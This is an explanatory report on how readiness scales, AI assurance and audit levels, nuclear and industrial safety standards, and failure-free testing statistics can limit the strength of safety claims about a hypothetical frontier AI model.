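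Ratings can also go out of date or turn out to be wrong. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for about one to six months, depending on the technology. On a US weather satellite programme, further testing showed that one technology was less mature than its developers had thought.

When a technology misses the required level, managers may let the project continue. At BP this requires a written report and the signatures of 15 people, including independent verifiers. The interviewers found no formal procedure for such waivers outside BP and the Department of Defense, even though missed levels were common.

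### Readiness levels for machine learning and autonomy

A machine learning model can fail because the data it receives in use differ from its training data, and NASA's levels don't specifically address this problem. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) therefore set out a version with ten levels, from 0 to 9, in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They considered NASA's full process excessive for most software, but thought machine learning teams too often went straight from training a model to deploying it.

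A review ends each level, and the group of reviewers widens as the project advances:

- **Levels 0 to 2, research.** The head of the research team alone reviews the theory at Level 0. The rest of the team checks the first experiments at Level 1. At Level 2, the researchers must support their earlier claims with reproducible tests, usually on simulated or benchmark data.
- **Levels 3 to 5, from prototype to product.** Engineers join at Level 3 to check the software's design and version control. At Level 4 the technology must work on real data, and reviewers consider privacy and security. Level 5 is the handover to a product team, and the review checks that the tests planned during research are complete.
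- **Levels 6 to 8, preparing for deployment.** The reviews cover code quality and legal compliance at Level 6, then data pipelines and test suites at Level 7. At Level 8, representatives of everyone with a stake in the system go through every requirement and decide whether to deploy it.
- **Level 9, deployment.** The system's owners and others with a stake in it repeat the review at regular intervals for as long as the system is in use.

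Projects can also move backwards, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". In a particle physics project, researchers returned from Level 4 to Level 2 to develop a faster method of analysis. After deployment, any change to a component requires a switchback to Level 7 or earlier. If the developer of Model M, the hypothetical frontier model, followed this rule, every update to the released model would require new integration tests and a new decision to deploy.

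Each project also keeps a "TRL Card", a short record of its level, test results and limits, so a reader who learns the level also learns where the results apply. One example describes a Level 4 program that helps doctors inspect brain tissue and classified the five main brain cancers with more than 97% accuracy. The card also lists the program's limits: a human expert must take part, the images must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and nobody has validated the program for other diseases.

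Lavin and colleagues support their framework with accounts of projects like these, which illustrate how the levels work but are weak evidence that using them prevents failures. The framework also assumes that a team will choose particular uses before deploying the system, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one level to describe. Model M, for example, might be at Level 9 for helping programmers and at Level 2 for controlling power grid equipment.

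Another adaptation, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), rates autonomous space technology on separate scales for readiness and trust. Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues published it on behalf of a working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. A single rating would hide the difference between the two. For example, a collision-avoidance program might be technically finished while satellite operators still have little reason to let it steer without supervision.

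### Scoring a capability apart from its evidence

NASA's levels combine what a technology can do with how convincingly its developers have shown it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) grades the two separately for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes.

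Assessors check 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise continue indefinitely, controlling consequential actions and protecting passwords. Each capability receives a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate evidence grade, from E1 for documentation to E5b for independent testing. Suppose the makers of two agents both say that their agent stops after 50 steps. One cites its manual, and the other cites an outside tester who watched the agent stop. The two agents could receive the same rating for this capability, but the first would have an evidence grade of E1 and the second E5b.

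The score combines the ratings, giving more weight to serious risks and more credit to stronger evidence. An agent earns a stripe for every 12.5 points, but it must also meet fixed requirements. Documentation and code are enough for the first two stripes, while any higher level requires evidence that the safety behaviours worked in actual runs. An agent with 50 points has enough points for four stripes, but would receive only two without that evidence.

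This resembles a claim cap because weak evidence limits the result, however good the system is. But the result is a rating of how well engineers have built the agent, not a claim about the chance of harm.

Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, with language models judging only the code and documentation. Seventeen agents received one stripe and one received two. The judges could not rate the other 12 because they had not seen the necessary files. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results, so the trial is better evidence about the method than about the agents. They have not yet validated the levels.

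When judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw a different selection of evidence. The choice of evidence affected the levels much more than inconsistency between judges did. If a developer could choose which evidence its assessors saw, even careful assessors might assign an AI model the wrong confidence class.

### AI Assurance Levels

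Outside auditors could reduce that problem if they had enough access to look for evidence themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far people can rely on an audit of a frontier AI developer. The audits it describes cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors can see and how much they must take on trust.

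AAL-1 corresponds to the best audits at the time of the January 2026 proposal. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the most advanced.

AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training process, records of the company's decisions, and how the company allocates computing power.

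At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company, such as hiding a failed test, that would affect their conclusions. Deception by the company's model is a separate concern. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet, and recommend research and early trials to make them so.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or people use it differently. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

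An assurance level rates the audit, not the model or its development phase. Suppose an AAL-2 audit during internal deployment finds that Model M's safeguards fail against skilled attackers, and an AAL-1 audit after general release finds nothing wrong. The earlier audit had the higher level even though its findings were worse, and a board would have good reason to take it more seriously.

A high assurance level would not show that the evidence was mature in every respect. An audit with deep access most directly provides independent checking, though it may also uncover missing evidence. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests honestly without showing that those tests predict what will happen in public use.

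### What each scale grades

Safety integrity levels in other industries attach target failure rates to safety functions. The scales described here contain no such figures.

| Scale | What it grades | Who assigns the grade | Effect on claims about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technology readiness levels | What a technology has done, and in what environment | Often its developers; an independent team for major US defence programmes | None, though a low level can block a project's next phase |
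| Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels | The maturity of a model, its data pipeline and its software; the lowest part sets the system's level | Reviewers, from one research leader at Level 0 to all interested groups at Level 8 | None, though teams document risks and limits for each project |
| Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels | An autonomous technology's readiness and, separately, trust in it | Meant for organisations that fund, develop or use space technology | No limit on a numerical risk claim |
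| AgentStripes | The engineering of one released version of an agent, and the evidence for it | Language-model judges rate the evidence, and fixed rules set the level | None, though an agent without evidence from runs cannot exceed two stripes |
| AI Assurance Levels | How far people can rely on an audit | Independent auditors state the level in their report | No fixed limit; a higher level justifies more trust in the audit's findings |

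Model M could do well on one scale and badly on another. After a year of public use, its developer might reasonably place it at NASA's level 9. An agent built on M might still earn only one stripe because its makers had published no evidence from runs, and the company's latest audit might be at AAL-1. A board couldn't determine from any of these grades whether the yearly chance of a severe incident was below 1 in 1,000. Turning a level into a claim cap requires knowing which bounds had proved justified for systems at that level. GAO's figures can't be used for this because they cover costs and delays rather than accidents.

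## How do other safety fields limit what may be claimed?

Some safety regulators go further than the readiness scales and restrict what a developer may claim. US nuclear law ties the claim to the stage a plant has reached. British nuclear guidance and two international standards cap the reliability a company may claim for software and ordinary control systems. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, restricts when its authors may give a probability. Standards for aircraft software and industrial safety systems instead require more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

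### Permission to build and permission to operate

The traditional route to a US power reactor has two main approvals, a construction permit and an operating licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue the permit while questions about the plant's safety are still open. Under the rules in the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, the NRC must find that:

- the applicant has described the proposed design and its main safety features;
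- any missing information can reasonably wait for the final safety report;
- the applicant has identified the safety features that still need research, and will run a programme reasonably designed to settle the open questions;
- there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle them by the latest completion date in the application, and that the plant can be built and run at the site without undue risk.

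Suppose a company wants to build a reactor with a new kind of emergency valve that nobody has tested at full temperature. To get a permit, the company can claim to have a good plan for finding out, before the plant is finished, whether the valve works, without claiming that it does. The permit doesn't approve the valve unless the company asks for that approval and the NRC grants it.

The operating licence requires much more:

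| | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | Preliminary | Final |
| State of the plant | Main features and design criteria described | Final design, with construction substantially complete |
| Open safety questions | Allowed, if research should settle them in time | The final design must give reasonable assurance of safety |
| Novel safety features | Research planned | Performance demonstrated by analysis, tests or experience, or by testing a prototype plant |

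For novel features, the company must also show that the features work acceptably together, and it must have enough data to check the tools used in its safety analysis. If it tests a prototype plant instead, the NRC can restrict where and how the prototype runs to protect the public during testing.

Both approvals depend on "reasonable assurance", which neither rule expresses as a percentage. For a permit, the NRC accepts a different claim, mostly about whether the applicant can resolve the remaining doubts in time, but it doesn't openly accept a lower degree of confidence. An early confidence class for AI could similarly let the developer of Model M claim that it has a credible plan for testing a safeguard, but not that the safeguard works.

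A new nuclear plant can also operate at limited power before it runs at full power. Under eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, an applicant involved in a licensing hearing can ask to test the reactor at up to 1% of full power, and then to operate at higher levels short of full power. Low-power tests produce evidence from the real plant while much less can go wrong. A limited release of an AI model has a similar purpose, but restricting the number of users may not reduce the worst possible harm in the same way.

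The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) considered the two-step system after three labour unions challenged a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. An advisory committee had warned in 1956 that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The Court upheld the permit because the regulator would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favour the company over the public. The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk.

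The reactor got its licence. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The metal came from a liner that the builders had added late in the design for safety. Douglas's objection applies to any staged scheme in which developers spend most of the money before the strictest review, and frontier AI developers also spend heavily on training before release.

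The two-step route is still in use, and the NRC (2026) has issued at least three construction permits for advanced reactors this year. A new optional set of rules, reproduced in Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*, keeps the provision for open safety questions. A wide-ranging proposal from the NRC (2026) would loosen other parts of the system, for instance by letting developers start some early site work once the agency has accepted their application for review. The final rule should appear in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

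### The British sequence of safety reports

In Britain, ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires licensed sites to produce safety cases for design, construction, manufacture, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. A new plant typically goes through these reports:

| Report | What it has to establish |
|---|---|
| Preliminary safety report | The main hazards, the approach to controlling them and the claims that later reports must support |
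| Pre-construction safety report | The detailed design will meet its safety objectives |
| Pre-commissioning safety report | The plant, as built, is ready for testing, first without nuclear material and then with it |
| Pre-operational safety report | The plant, as built and tested, is ready for normal operation |
| Operational safety case | The plant remains safe as it ages and as engineers modify it |
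| Decommissioning safety case | Workers can safely shut down and dismantle the plant |

The preliminary report can state claims before the company has the evidence for them. UK HPR1000's *Step 2* describes one such report, for a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain. That report gave a high-level overview of the safety case and set out the structure of the pre-construction report, which would supply the arguments and evidence. The public could comment on the preliminary report for more than nine months.

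A strict claim cap would prevent a developer from making a strong claim early. The British sequence lets the developer state the claim, but doesn't let it start operating in reliance on that claim until the evidence exists. Reviewers can therefore see from the start what the developer will have to prove, and can object if the planned evidence would not prove it. But an outsider may mistake a claim in a preliminary report for an established result.

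### Limits on software and control systems

A nuclear plant's protection system must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. ONR's guidance to inspectors has put the lowest failure rate that can justifiably be claimed for a computer-based safety system at 1 in 10,000 demands, given current techniques and factors such as the system's complexity. The latest edition, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), made no technical changes.

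Software needs a limit of this kind partly because it fails through mistakes in its specification, design or code, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. A plant can install four pumps and expect that they will rarely all wear out at once, but a single unusual combination of sensor readings could cause four computers running the same program to fail together. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing alone takes an impractical number of trials.

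ONR publishes a common position in which nuclear regulators from several countries agree that assessors of safety software must consider the quality of the methods used to specify, design and write it, as well as tests of the finished code. ONR therefore looks for evidence of good development practice and for checks by people independent of the developers. But even excellent work on both does not normally justify a claim beyond the limit.

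The limit affects how companies build plants. Suppose a safety analysis requires that the reactor fail to shut down no more than once in 10 million demands. The company can claim at most 1 in 10,000 for its computer system, which leaves it short by a factor of 1,000. It could add a second shutdown system made from simple wired relays, with a justified failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10 million, but a shared power supply or a faulty sensor used by both could undermine that independence. Without the limit, the company might have concluded that the software was good enough alone.

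Under ONR's guidance, inspectors could consider a failure rate below the current limit if advances in software engineering made a strong case for it possible. The limit is a judgement about assurance methods, so it applies to new and old programs alike.

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, limits the reliability a company may claim for an ordinary control system. For example, a level controller may adjust the inflow to a chemical tank. If the company has not designated the controller as a safety system, it may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or roughly one every 11 years. The standard reserves lower rates for safety systems, so a company that wants to claim one must design and assess the controller as a safety system, however good the controller's past record.

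IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, also limits how much protection a company may claim from an ordinary control system. Suppose a separate alarm, also of ordinary grade, can stop the tank from overflowing when the controller fails. The company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the alarm. The tank would then overflow about once every 114 years. If the company can tolerate only one overflow in 10,000 years, it must reduce the risk by a further factor of about 88, using a proper safety system or a change to the tank itself.

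These limits may be too strict for a particular product. A well-made controller could fail much less often than once in 11 years, and the company might spend money on protection it doesn't need. The standards apply the limits anyway, because otherwise every company could argue that its own equipment is exceptional. A cap on AI claims would involve the same trade-off, and its designers would have to decide what extra work could justify an exemption.

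### When a climate finding may carry a probability

The IPCC faces a different problem, because its authors assess thousands of studies of very uneven quality. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures and found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence. It recommended that they use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. The panel issued new guidance to its authors the same year.

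The guidance separates confidence from likelihood. Authors express confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far it agrees. They express likelihood in terms that stand for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The panel deliberately does not define confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or 95%.

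What authors may say depends on how much they know:

- If scientists poorly understand the process, or cannot measure it, authors describe only the evidence and the level of agreement.
- If they know the direction of a change but not its size, or can give only an order of magnitude, they may add a confidence level.
- If they can give a range, they may attach a likelihood to it where the evidence allows. Otherwise they give only a confidence level.
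- If they can determine a probability, or a full distribution of probabilities, they may state it.

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report, published in 2013 and 2014, a likelihood term also implied high or very high confidence unless otherwise stated.

The same report expressed less confidence in a warming projection than the model results alone would suggest. In one scenario with very high emissions, climate models projected that the world would be 2.6 to 4.8°C warmer by the end of the century than in 1986–2005. That range covered the middle 90% of the model results, which taken at face value would make it "very likely". The report kept the range but called it only "likely", because the models might share errors or leave something out.

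If applied to Model M, the guidance would rule out many numerical claims. If tests showed that a new safeguard made misuse harder, but not by how much, the developer could report that finding and its confidence in it, but could not use it to claim a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000.

Verbal claims can also mislead. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. The paper compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated their uncertainty, despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. The IPCC tries to avoid both mistakes by giving its terms fixed meanings and restricting when authors may use numbers. This has only partly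 worked. In 2009, David Budescu and other psychologists found that readers tended to interpret the panel's likelihood terms as less extreme than the authors intended.

### Grading by danger

IEC 61508 also defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how reliable a safety function must be. A safety function is a protective action, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full.

| Level | Allowed chance of failure on demand | Allowed dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
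|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The required level depends on the harm the function must prevent and on what other protection exists. The chemical tank whose risk had to be reduced by a further factor of about 88 would need a SIL 1 function. If an overflow could kill many people nearby, and the company could tolerate only one overflow in a million years, the same tank would need a reduction by a factor of about 8,800, which requires SIL 3. The company knows the same amount about the tank in both cases, but the greater danger requires more demanding design and testing.

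DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, applies the same principle without using failure rates. It assigns software to one of five design assurance levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Each level has a list of objectives, and someone other than the software's developer must check some of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
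|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become stricter. At Level C, they must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, such as both the "yes" and "no" branches of a check on altitude. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Under the standard, a company cannot convert a level into a failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but a company cannot cite Level A as proof that its software meets that figure.

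Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its software met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis that produced them.

Grading software by the danger it poses is reliable only if that danger is judged correctly. Even software that does exactly what its specification requires can cause an accident. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are a serious example. A false reading from a single sensor could make a flight-control function push the nose down, and Boeing had not dealt properly with that hazard. The company had rated unintended activation of the function in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

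A level based on danger can be fixed before engineers build anything and need not change as evidence accumulates, whereas a confidence class based on maturity would start low and could rise as the developer learned more. The first concerns how much confidence a decision requires, and the second how much the argument provides. Bloomfield and Rushby treat both as important. For less dangerous items, they would accept less evidence to save money, but they still insist on sound logic. If Model M were graded only by maturity, it might face the same cap whether it was a harmless writing assistant or could help attack a power grid. A scheme based only on danger would distinguish these cases but would not account for whether the developer had enough evidence for either. Frontier developers already use capability thresholds to trigger stronger safeguards, which is closer to grading by danger.

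General-purpose models are also hard to grade by danger because the harm depends on where people use them. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where others will use it, which leaves much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build applications. Model M might need little assurance to summarise letters but a great deal to control a chemical tank.

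### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a hot air duct. The risk came from changes made to the aircraft over several decades, including the addition of a cooling system in 1979 and air-to-air refuelling in the 1980s. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the fleet that should have identified the danger.

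Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, found in his independent review of October 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly, and the Ministry's project team failed to check it closely enough.

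In November 2004, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod and damaged the surrounding structure, but nobody used this warning to re-examine the safety case's assumptions.

The Nimrod had reached the last phase of development long before and would have qualified for NASA's readiness level 9. A cap based only on development phase would have let its owners make the strongest available claim, even though they lacked mature evidence about this particular hazard. A rule that counted open hazards, or required a reviewer to confirm that someone had resolved them, would have been more likely to block the claim.

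Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the Ministry set one up in 2010. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short, accessible, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, with fewer documents, and he wanted the people responsible for the aircraft to do more of the work. ONR later drew on his lessons in its guide for inspecting nuclear safety cases.

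Some of his warnings concern methods that AI developers now want to borrow. Authors who diagram their claims, arguments and evidence may be tempted to start with "the system is safe" and collect whatever supports it. Numerical probabilities can seem more precise than they are. He was equally wary of relying on a clean record, since by that standard the Piper Alpha oil platform was safe the day before it exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

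## How strong a claim can a body of evidence support?

A test record with no failures usually supports a much weaker claim than a safety case needs. It puts a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, and lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. Claims about severe harm often require a failure rate far lower than any developer could demonstrate by testing. In those cases, the remaining support has to come from argument and judgement, which are themselves uncertain.

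### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, and each test is an independent trial under the conditions of real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

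When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out, at 95% confidence, only death rates above about 1 in 100.

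Now suppose testers give Model M 3,000 realistic tasks in which it could cause a severe incident, and it never does. The upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per task. The developer's target is also 1 in 1,000, but for a whole year of use rather than a single task. If users gave Model M only 1,000 such tasks in a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per task would mean a 63% chance of at least one severe incident. With a million tasks, it would mean about 1,000 incidents.

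To support the yearly claim at a million tasks a year, the developer would have to show a failure rate below about 1 in a billion per task. That would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. A single failure would raise the required number to about 4.7 billion.

The 95% in this rule means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean, as a board might assume, that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the first kind of confidence, called classical, from the second, called Bayesian. A Bayesian statement also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before the tests began.

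### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft makers have faced this problem for decades because their target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an observer starts with no reason to trust or distrust the software, t hours without failure support only a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

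Stronger initial beliefs about a system's reliability can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who need a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The engineers would essentially have to believe the system had that chance before they started testing.

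Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults can take very long to cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

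A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail. If Model M's developer retrained it to remove a dangerous behaviour, the 3,000 runs from before the retraining would not show that the new version was safe.

A developer might point instead to its record with earlier systems. If all n of its previous products met their safety targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the expected chance that the next one will meet its own is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no convincing way to measure that resemblance. The assumption is especially doubtful for a frontier model built to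 do things earlier models could not.

Combining a good track record with clean tests supports a stronger claim than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the gain too small to reach the levels that aircraft require. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated testing possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator and the program that judged each result were correct.

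They also objected to readers who cited the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit on what anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system, the evidence about it and general knowledge of similar systems. They called it "absurd" to apply the same limits to every system. This is a serious objection to any class table that gives all models in a development phase the same cap. A table could partly meet it by allowing a tighter bound within the phase when the evidence is better.

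Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might set a less strict requirement for some systems when they first enter service. They want the people making that decision to treat it openly as a choice about acceptable risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to make the system look safer.

### How doubt adds to the claimed risk

Suppose Model M's developer nevertheless produces an argument for a very low yearly risk. The argument might be wrong, and the worst-case reading of Bloomfield and colleagues gives a formula for how much that possibility adds. Call the claimed bound y and the doubt about the claim x:

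- With probability 1 − x, the claim is true and the chance of failure is at most y.
- With probability x, the claim is false and the system is certain to fail.

The overall chance of failure can therefore be as high as (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy. Applied to a year of Model M's use, the formula gives these results:

| Claimed yearly bound | Doubt about the claim | Highest overall yearly chance |
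|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 5.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% |

If there is a 5% chance that the safety case is wrong, tightening its bound on the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the overall risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Almost all the remaining risk comes from that 5% chance.

Safety engineers sometimes try to make up for doubt by arguing for a stricter bound than they need. An engineer who needs to show that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 argues for 1 in 10,000, hoping that any remaining doubt will then be harmless. The last row of the table shows that the engineer must be 99.91% confident in the stricter bound for this to work. For an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express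 that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and limiting how wrong the bound could be would lower the result. With 5% doubt about a bound of 1 in 10,000, knowing that the true chance was at most 100 times the bound would lower the overall chance to about 6 in 10,000, which meets the target of 1 in 1,000. But the developer would need a separate argument that the yearly chance could not exceed 1 in 100 even if the main safety case failed. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such limits are harder to defend.

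Doubt can weaken a claim even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge a safety function in a case study from a nuclear research project. The experts could request more information and discuss their views. Three had strong doubts and gave the function a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it belonged in safety integrity level 2 or better, meaning fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands. Yet their beliefs implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100, on the boundary with level 1, because a small chance of a much worse rate raises the average considerably.

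This supports some assessors' habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2 but leaves substantial doubt. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how engineers had developed the protection software led to a reliability claim ten times weaker.

### Using confidence from before the tests

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a careful design review. Normally the assessor must first say how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people can justify beliefs that detailed, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient distribution. When tests produce few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can strongly affect the estimated failure rate.

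In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal." The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose Model M's design goal is 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, and its developer wants 95% confidence in a bound of 1 in 1,000. The developer starts out 90% confident that M meets the design goal. If testing produces no failures, the least favourable prior distribution puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the claimed bound, because a failure rate only slightly too high is the hardest to detect. Each clean run then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 1.001, so raising them from 9 to 1 to the required 19 to 1 takes about 750 clean runs. Starting from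 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, takes about 5,200.

Zhao and colleagues made the same calculation for self-driving cars. The claim was that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The goal was for the cars to be 100 times safer.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean tasks needed for Model M | Fatality-free miles needed for the cars |
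|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 750 | 69 million |
| 10% | About 5,200 | 476 million |
| Not used (classical method) | About 3,000 | 275 million |

Earlier confidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of the testing, but only if evidence supports it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the vehicle, and doesn't rely on machine learning. Engineers can check such a system by established methods. Model M's developer would need comparable evidence for its 90% figure. If the figure were only a guess, the developer should have done the 2,250 runs it saved.

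The method also produces its own claim cap. No number of clean runs by Model M can support a bound tighter than the design goal of 1 in 100,000, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower. New evidence about the design could justify claiming a lower rate. This cap comes from the evidence about a particular system, so it avoids Littlewood and Strigini's objection to applying one limit to everything.

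An updated system can require more testing than the original. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles it needed, and its maker releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original. The assessor had a separate reason to trust the original's design, but the only reason to trust the new version is that it's probably no worse. A frontier developer that carries evidence forward from one model version to the next would need to justify a similar comparison each time.

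A starting assumption that seems neutral can still be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared two ways of showing with 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 demands correctly. One treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, and required 4,602 demands without failure. The other kept only a few facts from that distribution, assumed the worst about the rest, and required 46,861. If one demand failed, the totals rose to 9,229 and 52,320.

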